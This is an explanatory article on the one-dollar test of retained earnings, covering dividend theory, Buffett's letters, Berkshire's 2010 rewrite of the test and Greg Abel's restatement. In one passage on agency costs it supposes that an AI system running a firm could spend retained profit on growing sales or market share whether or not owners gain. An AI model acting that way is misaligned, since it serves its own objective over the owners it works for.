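# Testing whether each retained dollar creates at least a dollar of owner value

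## Why companies keep profits, and how owners can gain without being paid

A company that has earned $100 of profit can send the money to its owners or keep it in the business. Under the one-dollar test, each dollar the company keeps should, over time, add at least one dollar to the value of its owners' holding. Warren Buffett, who ran the American conglomerate Berkshire Hathaway for decades, popularized a version of the test. Applying it first requires defining "keep" and "value" and explaining how owners can gain from a company that never pays them.

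A hypothetical bakery has 100 shares. It has $1,200 of ovens, flour and other assets, and it owes a bank $200. Its book value, which is the assets minus the debts recorded in its accounts, is $1,000. The owners put in $600 of that when they founded the bakery. The other $400 is profit from earlier years that the bakery never paid out. Accountants call this retained earnings, a term they use for both the profit a company keeps in a given year and the running total. This year the bakery has earned another $100, which is still in the till and isn't included in the figures above.

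Payout is cash that goes to owners, through either a dividend or a share repurchase. The bakery can pay out its $100 as a dividend of $1 per share, or spend it buying shares from owners who want to sell, which leaves the remaining owners with a larger part of the bakery. If it keeps the money instead, retained earnings rise to $500 and book value to $1,100. Both rise even if the bakery spends the money on a useless oven, and they stay higher at least until an accountant writes the oven down, so a rise in book value is poor evidence that keeping the money was wise.

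The owders could have invested the $100 elsewhere, and the return they could earn there at similar risk is called the required return. Suppose it is 8% a year and a new oven costs $100. If the oven adds $8 a year, forever, to what the bakery can pay its owners, they neither gain nor lose, because an investor who requires 8% would pay $100 for that income. An oven that adds $12 a year is worth $12 ÷ 0.08, or $150. One that adds only $4 a year is worth $50, so the owners have lost $50, even though the bakery is larger and more profitable than before.

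Intrinsic value is the present value of the cash a business will produce for its owners. Present value counts later money for less. At 8%, $108 due in a year is worth $100 today. If the bakery keeps producing $100 a year for its owners, its intrinsic value at that rate is $100 ÷ 0.08, or $1,250. Someone who expects only $90 a year would put it at $1,125, and no one can prove either estimate wrong today. Buffett told Berkshire's shareholders that he and his partner Charlie Munger could not state intrinsic value precisely for Berkshire or any other stock, in a passage excerpted in Value Investing World's *Warren Buffett's 2012 Shareholder Letter* (2013).

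By contrast, anyone can look up market value, which is the share price times the number of shares. If the bakery's shares trade at $12.50, its market value is $1,250. Market value may stay above or below intrinsic value for years. Owner value is what owners can collect from their holding, either as payouts or by selling it.

### Reasons to keep the money, good and bad

Most businesses have to keep some of their profit. Alfred Sloan, the chairman of General Motors, told *The New York Times* in 1935 that a company can seldom pay out all its earnings over the years, because it needs some for equipment and working capital. He added that a company may rightly pay out more than it earned in a year when business shrinks and frees up cash. *Corporate Payout Policy* (DeAngelo, DeAngelo and Skinner, 2008), a survey of the research, finds the same pattern across companies. Young firms often have more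 worthwhile projects than cash, so they keep what they earn. Established firms make most of the payouts, because their profits now exceed what they can usefully invest.

Keeping cash also spares a company from having to raise it. Outside buyers of new shares know less than the managers do and may suspect that managers sell shares when the price is too high, so they bid less. A sound company can then end up selling part of itself too cheaply or passing up a good project. In *Data Update 8 for 2026*, the finance scholar Aswath Damodaran (2026) calculates the cash a company could return as what remains after taxes, reinvestment and debt payments.

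Managers may also keep money that owners would use better. Running a bigger company usually brings more pay and standing, while the owners bear most of the loss if the money goes into weak projects. Economists call the resulting losses agency costs. Michael Jensen's 1986 article applied the idea to free cash flow, which is cash from operations minus spending on property and equipment. In *Agency Cost of Free Cash Flow, Capital Allocation, and Payouts*, DeAngelo, Kahle and Skinner (2025) credit the article with transforming how economists understand payouts. They also suggest that overconfidence, which leads managers to fund dubious projects they sincerely believe in, may turn out to explain more of the pressure for payouts than agency costs do. Similar problems can arise in an AI-run firm, where AI systems make most spending and operating decisions. An AI system draws no salary, but if its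 goal is to raise sales or market share, retained profit gives it more to spend on that goal whether or not the owners benefit. Either kind of management can produce self-serving growth, which is expansion that benefits the organization or those who run it but not its owners.

### Retained profit as a later dividend

Investors were slow to see retained profit as a gain. Berkshire Hathaway's 2019 letter to shareholders traces the change to Edgar Lawrence Smith, a little-known financial adviser who published a short book on common stocks in 1924. Smith had set out to show that bonds beat stocks when prices fall, but the record did not support this. John Maynard Keynes reviewed the book and thought its most novel point was that well-managed companies reinvest part of their profits, so shareholders benefit from compound interest as well as dividends. If the bakery keeps reinvesting at 12%, this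 year's $100 grows to about $311 in ten years. In the letter, Buffett agrees with Smith but cautions that retained profits sometimes produce nothing.

In 1938, John Burr Williams dealt with the possibility that a company could grow very fast and still leave its owners with almost nothing. Williams had been a securities analyst in the 1920s and went to Harvard after the crash of 1929 to find out what shares are worth. One company he had followed, American and Foreign Power, had traded at more than 100 times its yearly earnings and then fallen from nearly $200 a share to about $2. It had doubled its assets in 1929, but Williams calculated that it would have had to multiply them by five in five years to justify its 1930 price. He doubted that it could buy so many properties without driving up their prices until the purchases brought no gain.

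His thesis became *The Theory of Investment Value*, which argued that a share is worth the present value of its future dividends. The obvious objection was that earnings should count, since they belong to the owners whether or not the company pays them out. Prakapenka's *Why dividends matter* quotes his answer. If a company reinvests its retained earnings successfully, they will produce dividends later, which the formula already includes. If they never produce dividends, they should not be counted, for "then they are money lost." Adding this year's retained $100 to the dividends it later produces would count the same money twice.

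"Dividends" here has to cover every way cash can come out of a company, including what owners receive when it winds up or a buyer takes it over. Benjamin Graham, the founder of value investing, reviewed the book and thought its emphasis on dividends was a much-needed warning to Wall Street, according to CFA Institute's *The Theory of Investment Value* (2012). Buffett restated the idea more broadly in 1992, writing that any business's value depends on the cash that will flow in and out over its remaining life, discounted at an appropriate rate.

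Williams also explains why a share in a company that pays its owners nothing can still sell for a good price. The buyer provides the seller's cash because he expects either to receive cash from the company or to sell the share to somebody else. However many times the share is resold, its price is justified only if the company will eventually pay a shareholder. Williams calls a buyer who cares only about the resale price a speculator.

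### The argument that payout makes no difference

In 1961 the economists Merton Miller and Franco Modigliani concluded that, under certain conditions, a company's payout policy has no effect on its value, which seems to contradict Williams. As Chicago Booth's *Why Merton Miller Remains Misunderstood* explains, they held constant the cash coming into the firm and the investments it makes. The company can still pay a larger or smaller dividend by selling new shares to cover a shortfall or buying back shares to use up a surplus.

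Suppose the bakery has found the oven that costs $100 and is worth $150, and will buy it whatever dividend it pays. With the oven, the business is worth $1,250 + $150 = $1,400.

- If the bakery keeps its $100 of profit and buys the oven, it pays no dividend. Each of the 100 shares is worth $14.
- If the bakery pays the $100 as a dividend, it must raise another $100 for the oven by selling new shares. The business is again worth $1,400, of which the newcomers hold $100. The original owners hold $1,300, or $13 a share, and each share has also brought them $1 in cash.

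An original owner has $14 for each share in both cases. The $50 gain comes from the oven, and the dividend only changes how much of the owner's wealth is in cash.

The result depends on conditions that DeAngelo and Karpoff (2026) list in *MM, Coase, and Corporate Finance*: the firm's investments are fixed, there are no taxes, trading is free, no investor or firm can move prices by its own trades, and share prices already reflect everything that anyone knows, including managers. Real markets meet none of these fully. A tax on dividends or on retained earnings would make one choice better for owners than the other, and so would a dividend that gave investors new information about the firm's prospects. The first condition matters most for a test of retained profit, because by fixing investment in advance, Miller and Modigliani ruled out the possibility that a manager keeps $100 and wastes it.

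### Selling a few shares instead of taking a dividend

If payout policy can be neutral, an owner who needs cash from a company that pays no dividend should be able to create one by selling a few shares. Buffett worked through an example in his 2012 letter for Berkshire shareholders who wanted to know why the company paid no dividend.

Two people own equal halves of a business with a net worth, or book value, of $2 million. It earns 12% on that, or $240,000 a year, and can earn 12% on whatever it reinvests. Outsiders are always willing to buy in at 125% of net worth, so each half has a market value of $1.25 million.

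Under the first plan, the business pays out a third of its earnings. Each owner receives $40,000 in the first year, and the remaining $160,000 stays in. Net worth, dividends and share value all then grow by 8% a year. Under the second plan the business pays nothing and grows by 12% a year, and each owner sells 3.2% of his or her shares every year. At the outset 3.2% of $1.25 million is also $40,000. After ten years the two plans compare as follows:

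| After ten years | Dividend plan | Share-selling plan |
|---|---|---|
| Net worth of the business | $4,317,850 | $6,211,696 |
| Each original owner's part of it | 50% | 36.12% |
| Market value of that part | $2,698,656 | $2,804,425 |
| Yearly cash to each owner | $86,357 | about 4% more |

The owner who sells ends up with a smaller part of a much larger business, and is about 4% better off in both wealth and income. At the first sale, the owner collects $40,000 for shares backed by $32,000 of net worth. From then on, the business grows 12% a year while the owner's share count falls 3.2% a year, so the holding grows about 8.4% a year, compared with 8% under the dividend plan.

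This is consistent with Miller and Modigliani, because the business invests different amounts under the two plans. In their argument, a business that paid a dividend would sell new shares to keep its investment up. In Buffett's dividend plan, the business instead invests $80,000 less in the first year, which would have earned 12%. Buyers pay $1.25 for each dollar of net worth, which is what an investor who required 9.6% a year would pay if that dollar earned its owners 12 cents a year. The extra investment therefore earns more than such an investor requires, and the owner who sells shares collects part of the difference.

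The example also assumes what the one-dollar test is supposed to check. Each retained dollar adds $1.25 of market value because Buffett set the price at 125% of net worth. Had he set it at 80%, each owner's holding would have been worth $800,000 at the start, and each would have had to sell 5% of their shares a year to raise the same $40,000 in the first year. The holding would have grown by 6.4% a year, and after ten years it would have been worth about 14% less than under the dividend plan. Buffett thought both assumptions, the 12% return and the premium over net worth, were reasonable for Berkshire but not certain, and said he would reconsider the policy if the prospects for either became much worse.

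Buffett gave two more reasons for preferring selling shares to dividends. A dividend pays every owner at the same rate, while an owner who sells can choose how much to take, and many of Berkshire's 600,000 shareholders were still saving and probably wanted nothing. Taxes also favour selling, because an owner pays tax on the whole of a dividend but only on the profit from a sale. Buffett's own holding supported his main point, since its book value rose from $28.2 billion to $40.2 billion over seven years even though he gave away about 4¼% of his Berkshire shares each year.

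### What happens if the cash never comes out

*The irrelevance of the MM dividend irrelevance theorem* (DeAngelo and DeAngelo, 2006) identifies a gap in Miller and Modigliani's 1961 argument that bears directly on a company that pays its owners nothing. According to the paper, Miller and Modigliani's assumptions together force the firm to pay out 100% of its free cash flow. The firm may pay a larger dividend and sell shares to fund it, or pay a smaller one and buy shares back, but it cannot let spare cash build up, because that would count as a change in investment. Miller and Modigliani therefore compared only different ways of paying out the full amount.

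If a firm is free to hold back cash, payout policy matters even in a market with no taxes or trading costs. Suppose the bakery has no oven worth buying and puts its $100 into securities that earn the required 8%. If it pays out the proceeds in ten years, the owners receive about $216, which has a present value of $100, so they lose nothing by waiting. If it never pays out the money, the present value of what they receive is zero, even though the securities earned the required return. Delaying payouts therefore need not harm owners, but reducing the total value paid out over the life of the firm does. For this reason, DeAngelo and DeAngelo (2007), in *Payout Policy Pedagogy*, want teachers to stop using the irrelevance result as the starting point and to teach managers the rule of "full payout", which is to distribute the whole value that the firm's investments create.

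Owners cannot avoid the loss by selling shares either. If buyers came to expect that only half of the bakery's cash would ever reach its owners, they would pay $625 for the whole business instead of $1,250, and an owner who sold would take the loss immediately. The same lower price would limit how much an owner could borrow against the shares. DeAngelo and Karpoff say that trades between investors cannot make up for a firm that delivers less to all of them. Buffett's sellers could count on 125% of net worth only as long as buyers believed that the company would eventually pay out its accumulated profits to somebody.

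Aivazian and Callen (2023), in *Some Fallacies in Corporate Finance*, reject the 2006 argument that dividends matter in frictionless markets. They rely on the Coase theorem, which holds that if bargaining costs nothing, people will agree on the most valuable use of a resource, whoever controls it at the start. A firm that hoarded cash would be worth more to someone who would pay it out, so a buyer would take over the firm and do so. DeAngelo and Karpoff answer that the 2006 paper had already separated the policies a firm could choose from the one it would end up with under costless bargaining. Both sides agree that hoarding destroys value and that costless bargaining would stop it. But real takeovers are slow and expensive, so an owner cannot count on one.

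DeAngelo, DeAngelo and Stulz (2004), in *Dividend Policy, Agency Costs, and Earned Equity*, calculated that if the 25 largest long-standing dividend payers of 2002 had never paid a dividend, their managers would have controlled a combined $1.8 trillion in cash, or 51% of the companies' assets. The companies actually held $160 billion in cash, or 6% of their assets.

A company that goes years without paying its owners is not necessarily hoarding. Microsoft built up cash for years, partly in case it lost lawsuits, and in July 2004, with many of them settled, it announced that it would distribute $75 billion over four years. Amazon went decades without paying a dividend, but its shareholders could still sell at a profit to buyers who expected the value to reach shareholders eventually. Until a company pays out, though, its owners must judge it by its share price and accounts.

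## How Berkshire Hathaway stated the test and later rewrote it

The one-dollar test began as a way of choosing other companies' shares. In 1982 Berkshire owned minority stakes in several large companies and included only their dividends in its reported earnings. The insurer GEICO paid Berkshire $3.5 million in dividends after tax that year, while Berkshire's share of the profit GEICO kept was another $23 million. Berkshire's share of the profit kept by four such companies was well over $40 million, more than its total reported earnings.

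In *Warren Buffett's 1982 Shareholder Letter*, Buffett argued that the value of this uncounted profit depended on how well the companies used it. His job was to pick businesses that would eventually turn each retained dollar into at least a dollar of market value, and he reported that the holdings had met this goal as a group. Some companies had kept profits that added almost nothing to their market value or even reduced it, while others had turned a dollar into two or more. The gains also came irregularly.

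A year later Buffett applied the standard to Berkshire itself. A merger with Blue Chip Stamps had helped raise the number of shareholders from about 1,900 to about 2,900, and he set out Berkshire's principles for the newcomers in *Warren Buffett’s 1983 Shareholder Letter*. One was to check whether keeping its earnings had brought shareholders "at least $1 of market value for each $1 retained." He said that Berkshire had passed so far and that he would keep applying the test "on a five-year rolling basis," so each year's check would cover the latest five years. He expected the test to become harder to pass as the company grew.

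### The reasoning in the 1984 letter

*Warren Buffett's 1984 Shareholder Letter* explained the rule at length, starting with the profits it does not cover. When prices are rising, a business may have to keep part of its reported profit just to maintain its position. Suppose one of the bakery's ovens cost $100, has worn out, and now costs $140 to replace. The bakery deducted only $100 from profit over the oven's life, so the other $40 has to come out of reported profit. Buffett called such profits restricted earnings. A company that pays them out will sell less, lose ground to competitors or weaken its finances. Unrestricted earnings are the profits it could pay out without that harm, and they are the only ones managers have a real choice about.

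Restricted earnings can still be a bad investment. About a decade earlier, shares in Consolidated Edison, New York's electric utility, had fallen as low as a quarter of book value, largely because of harsh regulation. Buffett took this to mean that each dollar the utility kept became only 25 cents of market value, yet the company still reinvested most of its earnings. Owners of such a company can't take the money out without damaging the business, but they should value each retained dollar at much less than a dollar.

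Buffett thought a company should keep unrestricted earnings only if there was a reasonable prospect that each dollar kept would create at least one dollar of market value. He preferred forecasts supported by past results, but accepted a careful analysis of the future where that was more appropriate. He used an imaginary bond to show why retained money meets this condition only if it earns at least the required return.

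The bond carries no risk, pays 10% a year forever, and lets its holder take each payment in cash or in more of the same bonds. Someone with $100 of these bonds is due $10 a year. If they take the payment in bonds, they get $10 of new bonds, which pay $1 a year forever. The value of that $1 a year depends on the interest rate on other long-term, riskless bonds.

| Rate on other bonds | Payment taken in cash | Payment taken in new bonds |
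|---|---|---|
| 5% | $10 | $1 ÷ 0.05 = $20 |
| 10% | $10 | $1 ÷ 0.10 = $10 |
| 15% | $10 | $1 ÷ 0.15 = $6.67 |

If the market rate is 5%, the new bonds are worth at least $20, and they may be worth more because they also carry the right to reinvest at 10% while everyone else earns 5%. Even a holder who needs cash for groceries should take the bonds and sell them. If the market rate is 15%, the holder should take the cash even if he has no use for it. If he wants more of the 10% bonds, he can buy them from other holders at about 67 cents on the dollar, so his $10 buys $15 of bonds instead of $10.

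A company's owners face the same choice with less information, since nobody guarantees what the company will earn on the profit it keeps. They have to guess the average return over the next several years. After that, the arithmetic is the same as in the bakery's decision about a new oven.

Buffett thought managers already reasoned this way about their subsidiaries. He described a chief executive with one subsidiary that earns 5% on additional money and another that earns 15%. The chief executive orders the first to hand over all the cash it can spare and invests it in the second. He also expects the managers of each subsidiary to explain in full why they should keep any earnings. But if the parent company has a long record of earning 5% on additional money while its shareholders could get 10% elsewhere, Buffett wrote, the same chief executive will probably just pay the industry's customary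 dividend. The chief executive will also seldom give shareholders the analysis he demands from his subsidiaries.

Buffett also warned that a strong core business can hide bad investments elsewhere in a company. He added that a company whose shares sell far below intrinsic value can often buy $2 of value for $1 by repurchasing them, which sets a high bar for any new project. Corporate acquisitions almost never do as well.

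By this reasoning, Berkshire had been right to pay no dividend. Berkshire and two companies it later absorbed had first made their money from textiles, department stores and trading stamps. By 1984 the textile business earned almost nothing, the department stores had shrunk after large losses, and trading-stamp sales had fallen to about 5% of their former level. Buffett wrote that if the three companies had paid out all their earnings, they would almost certainly have had no earnings left. Instead, they had moved the money into better businesses. The test therefore allows a company to reinvest its earnings in a different business.

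Buffett promised to keep retaining all earnings as long as he expected returns high enough to produce a dollar of market value per dollar retained. If his estimate fell below that, Berkshire would pay out all the unrestricted earnings it couldn't use well. He would forecast Berkshire's prospects to decide what to do with the current year's profit, and look at its record to check how earlier forecasts had turned out. He chose a five-year average for the record because yearly results swung so much. *An Owner's Manual* (Buffett, 1996), a booklet that Berkshire updated over the years, repeated the 1983 principle. An edition published before the principle was rewritten added that Berkshire still passed the test, though with more difficulty, and would pay out its earnings if it could no longer create extra value by keeping them.

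### A shareholder does the sum

At Berkshire's annual meeting in May 2009, the journalist Carol Loomis read out a question from Peter Sargent, a shareholder in Yardley, Pennsylvania. According to the transcript in Buffett Knowledge Map's *2009 Annual Meeting*, Sargent had calculated that Berkshire earned $29,207 a share from 2004 through 2008. Berkshire had retained all of it. The shares started the period at $84,250, so they needed to reach $113,457 to pass the test. They ended 2008 at $96,600, a gain of $12,350, or about 42 cents for each dollar retained. Sargent asked whether Berkshire would now pay a dividend.

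Buffett first pointed out that some of the $29,207 came from selling investments that had risen in value before 2004, so those gains were not value that Berkshire had created in the period. But he conceded that Berkshire would have taken a loss if it had sold, at 31 December 2008 prices, everything it had bought with the retained money.

Buffett added that Berkshire also compared the growth of its book value with the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, and had never fallen behind over any five-year period. Its shares also still sold for more than book value, so in his view each dollar it had ever retained was worth more than a dollar. Munger said that he didn't get too excited about "oddball things that happen once every 50 years." The Inoculated Investor's notes from the meeting, *2009 Berkshire Hathaway Annual Meeting* (2009), record Buffett as saying that Berkshire would not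 start paying a dividend. They also record him as suggesting that 2008 was an aberration, and that more years like it would make a case that Berkshire had missed its goals.

### The two-part replacement

Early in 2010 Berkshire published a correction, which also appears in its *2010 Annual Report*. Buffett left the 1983 principle unchanged and wrote underneath that he should have worded the sentence about the five-year test differently. He explained that when the stock market falls sharply over five years, investors may pay a smaller premium over Berkshire's book value than before, and Berkshire then fails the test however well it has invested.

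Berkshire's figures for 2004–08 fit this explanation. Book value per share, worked back from the 2009 figure in *Warren Buffett’s 2009 Shareholder Letter*, was about $50,500 at the end of 2003 and $70,500 at the end of 2008. The shares sold for 67% more than book value at the start and 37% more at the end. At an unchanged premium, they would have reached nearly $118,000 and passed the test. The next step is to remove such price swings from the calculation.

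Buffett also disclosed an older failure that Sargent had not asked about. Berkshire had fallen "far short" in 1971–75, before he wrote the principle. According to the yearly figures in Berkshire Hathaway's 2014 letter, book value per share rose by about 91% over those five years, but the share price was almost unchanged, so the retained earnings had added no market value. The price then more than doubled in 1976, and by the end of 1979 it was nearly eight times as high as in 1975. If Berkshire had obeyed its five-year check and begun paying out its earnings in 1976, it would have done so just before a run of very good years. The 1983 statement that Berkshire had passed "to date" was therefore not true of every five-year period.

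The replacement asks two questions about each five-year period:

- Did Berkshire's book value grow faster than the S&P 500, including dividends?
- Did the shares consistently sell for more than book value?

If the answer to both is yes, Buffett wrote, retaining earnings has made sense.

On the first question, Berkshire's book value grew faster than the index in all 42 overlapping five-year periods listed in the 2010 report, from 1965–69 to 2006–10. The smallest margin was in 2003–07, when book value grew by 13.3% a year and the index by 12.8%. In 2004–08, the period of Sargent's complaint, book value grew by 6.9% a year while the index lost 2.2%.

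The second question is harder to reconcile with Buffett's explanation because its answer still depends on the share price. Berkshire's published growth rates imply that its shares sold for roughly $40 at the end of 1975, when book value was about $95. Berkshire would therefore also have failed the replacement test in 1971–75, the period Buffett cited to show that the original was faulty.

### What happened in 2009–13

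The new test is easy to pass when share prices fall and hard to pass when they rise quickly, because Berkshire's book value includes many whole businesses that its accounts don't revalue with the market. Share prices rose quickly after 2009, and by the end of 2012 book value had grown by about 62% in four years and the S&P 500 by about 72%, based on the 2010 report and Berkshire Hathaway's 2012 letter. The index grew faster again in 2013, so Berkshire failed the first part of its test for the five years from 2009 to 2013.

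When a shareholder asked at the 2013 meeting whether Berkshire could be sure of matching the index, Buffett warned that this was "certainly not assured" and that Berkshire might be about to have its first losing five-year period, according to *Berkshire Hathaway Annual Meeting Notes 2013* (2016). He had promised in the 2012 letter that he and Munger would not change yardsticks, whatever the results. The Rational Walk's *An Examination of Berkshire Hathaway’s Retained Earnings Test* (2014), an article on an investment site whose contributors owned Berkshire shares, quoted the promise and examined what failing the test should mean.

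The article gave reasons to doubt the verdict. Berkshire bought the railroad Burlington Northern Santa Fe in February 2010. Over nearly four years, shares in Union Pacific, the most similar publicly traded railroad, rose by more than 170%, while the value of Berkshire's own railroad on its books changed only by the earnings the railroad kept. The article estimated that this alone might make Berkshire's book value too low by tens of billions of dollars. Berkshire's shares also still sold for more than book value, so the company passed the second part of the test.

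The verdict mattered because Berkshire had earned more than $60.5 billion since the start of 2009, nearly 44% of all the earnings it had retained in its history. The article recommended waiting before paying a dividend, since a payout would leave Buffett with less to invest if prices fell. It proposed comparing Berkshire with the index over a full rise and fall of the market. Berkshire continued to retain its earnings. During the five years, it had spent only a tiny fraction of its profit on buying back shares.

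In its 2014 annual report, Berkshire added its share price to the yearly table, which had previously compared only book value with the S&P 500. The index had beaten book value in four of the latest five years. Fortune called the new table a sort of compromise between yardsticks. Over 50 years, book value had grown by 751,113% and the share price by 1,826,163%. Buffett thought the share price now matched the growth in intrinsic value more closely than book value did.

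### A repair, or a test changed after it was failed

In the 1982 letter, Buffett stopped using Berkshire's return on equity capital, which had been his main measure of a single year's performance, after it fell from 15.2% to 9.8%. He told shareholders to distrust him for doing so, because managers seldom drop a yardstick that flatters them. He compared managers who drop unflattering ones to an archer who shoots at a blank canvas and then paints the bullseye around the arrow. He used the same image in the 2010 report, which also contains the rewritten test.

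The Rational Walk's *Buffett Clarifies Retained Earnings Policy* (2010) pointed out that anyone should be sceptical when a company changes a long-standing test it has just failed, even if the chief executive is Warren Buffett. Several details support the suspicion. Berkshire had never failed the book-value comparison when Buffett chose it. In 1983 he had compared five-year growth in book value with a different benchmark, the return on equity of American industry as a whole. The rewritten note also dropped the promise to pay out earnings if Berkshire couldn't create extra value by keeping them, so shareholders could not tell what should happen after a failure.

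There is also a good case that Buffett repaired a real fault. The Rational Walk noted that, under a strict reading of the old rule, Berkshire would have had to pay a dividend in February or March 2009, when shares were cheap and it could use the cash to buy them. Few shareholders would have wanted that. Buffett had also conceded Sargent's point in public and volunteered the failure of 1971–75. Berkshire failed part of the new test within four years, and he did not rewrite the principle again to escape the result. This record makes the harshest reading unlikely. Still, a test gives owners little protection if the company does nothing after failing it.

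The more serious objection is that the replacement test, which compares price with book value, gives an average for all the money ever put into the business and doesn't show what the latest retained earnings added. Buffett reasoned that if the shares sell for more than book value, every retained dollar is worth more than a dollar. The Rational Walk replied that a high price may reflect decades of good decisions, and that a company can waste its latest earnings while its shares still sell well above book value. The Consolidated Edison example in the 1984 letter relied on the same average, though the average may be a better guide for a utility, if regulators allow new equipment to earn about as little as the old.

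The bakery could pass both parts of the replacement test while wasting the profit it retains. It has a book value of $1,000, earns $100 a year and has a market value of $1,250, or 12.5 times its profit. Suppose that for four years it spends all its profit on ovens that earn only 4%, and that investors keep paying 12.5 times profit for the business. It retains about $425, so its book value rises to $1,425, or by 9.3% a year, and its market value rises to about $1,462. If the S&P 500 returned 8% a year, the bakery passes, because its book value has grown faster than the index and its shares still sell for more than book value. But the $425 has added only $212 of market value, or 50 cents per dollar. The bakery would have failed the original test at once, but it fails the replacement only in the fifth year, when its market value drops below its book value.

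Buffett's correction addressed a real weakness in the test, since a fall in the whole market can make good investments look bad. But the rewritten test no longer directly compared the money Berkshire had kept with the value its owners had gained.

### Greg Abel's version

Greg Abel succeeded Buffett as chief executive in January 2026 and published his first letter to shareholders that February. *Berkshire CEO Abel assures investors after taking baton from Buffett* (Stempel, 2026) reported that Berkshire then held about $373 billion in cash and had not repurchased any shares since the spring of 2024. It also paid no dividend, so it had been keeping everything it earned. *Berkshire Hathaway shareholders just woke up to a letter by someone other* (Funk, 2026) reported that on the day of the letter, Berkshire announced a $4.5 billion write-down on two earlier investments that had done badly,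 its stakes in the food company Kraft Heinz and the oil company Occidental Petroleum.

The Irish Times' *Greg Abel tells Berkshire Hathaway investors that cash pile not a retreat* (2026) reports that Abel denied the cash meant Berkshire was retreating from investing, and pointed to its $9.7 billion purchase of a chemicals business. He also kept the policy of paying no dividend as long as each retained dollar is "reasonably likely" to create more than one dollar of market value for shareholders, as quoted in Insurance Journal's *Berkshire Hathaway’s Abel Vows Firm Will Thrive Beyond Buffett* (2026). Abel would repurchase shares when, after consulting Buffett, he believed they were selling below intrinsic value.

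Abel's condition is close to the one in the 1984 letter, except that he asks for more than a dollar where Buffett asked for at least a dollar. Both are forecasts by the people who hold the money. Abel's sentence doesn't include a five-year period or an index, so shareholders who want to check the forecasts have to calculate the market value gained per retained dollar themselves.

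## Measuring market value gained per dollar retained

A shareholder can run the one-dollar test using a company's annual reports and share price. The basic method is to divide the rise in the company's market value over a period by the profit it retained in that period.

### The calculation

A hypothetical brewery has no debt and a market value of $1,000. Its owners calculate the ratio in five steps.

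1. They choose a period of four years, during which market value rises from $1,000 to $1,600.
2. They add up the profits for those years, which are $100, $105, $110 and $115, or $430 in total.
3. They subtract payouts. The brewery paid $30 in dividends and bought back no shares, so it retained $400.
4. They subtract any money the brewery raised by selling new shares from the rise in market value. It sold none, so the gain is $600.
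5. They divide $600 by $400 and get 1.5, or $1.50 of market value for each dollar retained.

New shares need an adjustment because they raise market value even if the company has retained nothing. If buyers of new shares had put in $100, only $500 of the gain could have come from anything else, and the ratio would be 1.25. Issuing shares to pay for an acquisition or in exchange for bonds has the same effect. In *Eurostoxx 50*, a study of shareholder returns at 50 large European companies, Fernández and Villanueva (2005) subtract both new share money and converted bonds from the gain. They also add dividends and repurchases to measure the owners' whole return. The one-dollar test already subtracts payouts from profit, so adding them to the gain would count them twice.

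Peter Sargent, the Berkshire shareholder who presented his calculation to Buffett in 2009, worked per share instead. In his version, money spent on repurchases stays in the retained total, and the benefit appears as a higher price for each remaining share. Either version works, but mixing them overstates the company's result. Deducting repurchases from retained profit and then using the rise in the share price counts the benefit of the repurchases but not their cost.

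The profit figure needs care too, because profit from selling an investment may include gains from before the period began, as Buffett pointed out to Sargent. The accounts also don't separate out restricted earnings, which the business needs just to hold its position. The ratio means little for a company that retains almost nothing. If the brewery had paid out $420 of its $430 and its market value had risen by $100, the ratio would be 10, although $10 of retained profit can hardly have produced the gain. The ratio can't be calculated for a company that made losses or paid out more than it earned.

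### When the ratio reaches one

A simple model of share value shows what return a company must earn on retained profit to pass the test. Suppose a company earns E a year forever and pays all of it out. If its owners require a return of k, the company is worth E/k. If it instead retains an amount R once and invests it at a return of r, its profit rises by rR every year.

- Value before: E/k
- Value after: (E + rR)/k
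- Gain: rR/k
- Gain per dollar retained: r/k

The ratio is therefore at least one whenever r is at least k, the same rule that applied to the bakery's ovens. Morgan Stanley analysts Mauboussin and Callahan (2023) reach the same result for all of a company's capital, including debt, in *ROIC and the Investment Process*. If the brewery's owners require a 10% return, each dollar the brewery invests at 5% adds 50 cents of value.

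The result also holds for a company that retains all its profit each year and earns exactly the required return. If that return is 10%, a business worth $1,000 earns $100 and grows to $1,100, then earns $110 and grows to $1,210. The gain of $210 equals the profit retained.

Finance courses teach the same idea as Walter's model. eFinanceManagement's *Walter's Theory on Dividend Policy* gives its formula for the price of a share, where E is earnings per share and D is the dividend:

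P = D/k + [r(E − D)/k]/k

This rearranges to P = [D + (r/k)(E − D)]/k, so a dollar of retained profit counts r/k times as much as a dollar paid out. When r equals k, the company can pay out any share of its profit without changing the share price, as Serampore College's *Dividend Decision* (2020) explains. The model assumes that the company finances itself only from retained earnings, lasts forever, and has the same r and k however much it invests. The last assumption is the least realistic. A sensible company takes its best projects first, so its return usually falls as it retains more, and the first dollar it retains in a year may easily create a dollar of value even if the last one doesn't.

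### When the price rises faster than profit

If the brewery's ratio of 1.5 came from the formula, the retained money would have earned 15%. It earned only 5%. Over four years, the brewery retained $400, and the earnings investors expected for the coming year rose by $20, from $100 to $120.

The rest of the gain came from investors paying more for each dollar of yearly profit, $10 at the start and $13.33 by the end. The starting multiple of 10 is what to expect at a 10% required return, since Athenarium's *The one dollar test*, summarizing earlier work by Mauboussin and Callahan, notes that a company earning just its cost of capital should have a price-earnings ratio equal to one divided by its cost of equity.

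| | Start | End | End, at the original multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profit expected in the coming year | $100 | $120 | $120 |
| Price per dollar of that profit | $10 | $13.33 | $10 |
| Market value | $1,000 | $1,600 | $1,200 |
| Gain per dollar retained | | $1.50 | $0.50 |

At the original multiple, the gain is $200 and the ratio is 0.5, which matches r/k for a 5% return and a 10% required return. The other $400 is re-rating, the change in market value that occurs when investors pay a different price per dollar of earnings. An analyst could instead value the extra $20 of profit at the new multiple, which gives a gain of $267 and a ratio of 0.67, but the brewery would still fail the test because the ratio is below 1.

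The owners can still collect the whole $600 if they sell at the new price. But they would have had more if the brewery had retained nothing. It would have kept earning $100 a year and paid out $400 over the four years, and at the new multiple it would have been worth $1,333. That comes to $1,733, compared with $1,630 in market value and dividends under its actual policy. The re-rating hid a loss of about $103, before counting anything the owners could have earned on the larger dividends.

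*Warren Buffett's 1993 Shareholder Letter* reported that Berkshire's book value and intrinsic value had each grown by roughly 14% that year, while its share price rose 39%. Buffett expected price and intrinsic value to roughly converge over time, but a shareholder who ended the calculation in December 1993 would have credited retained earnings with the extra rise in price.

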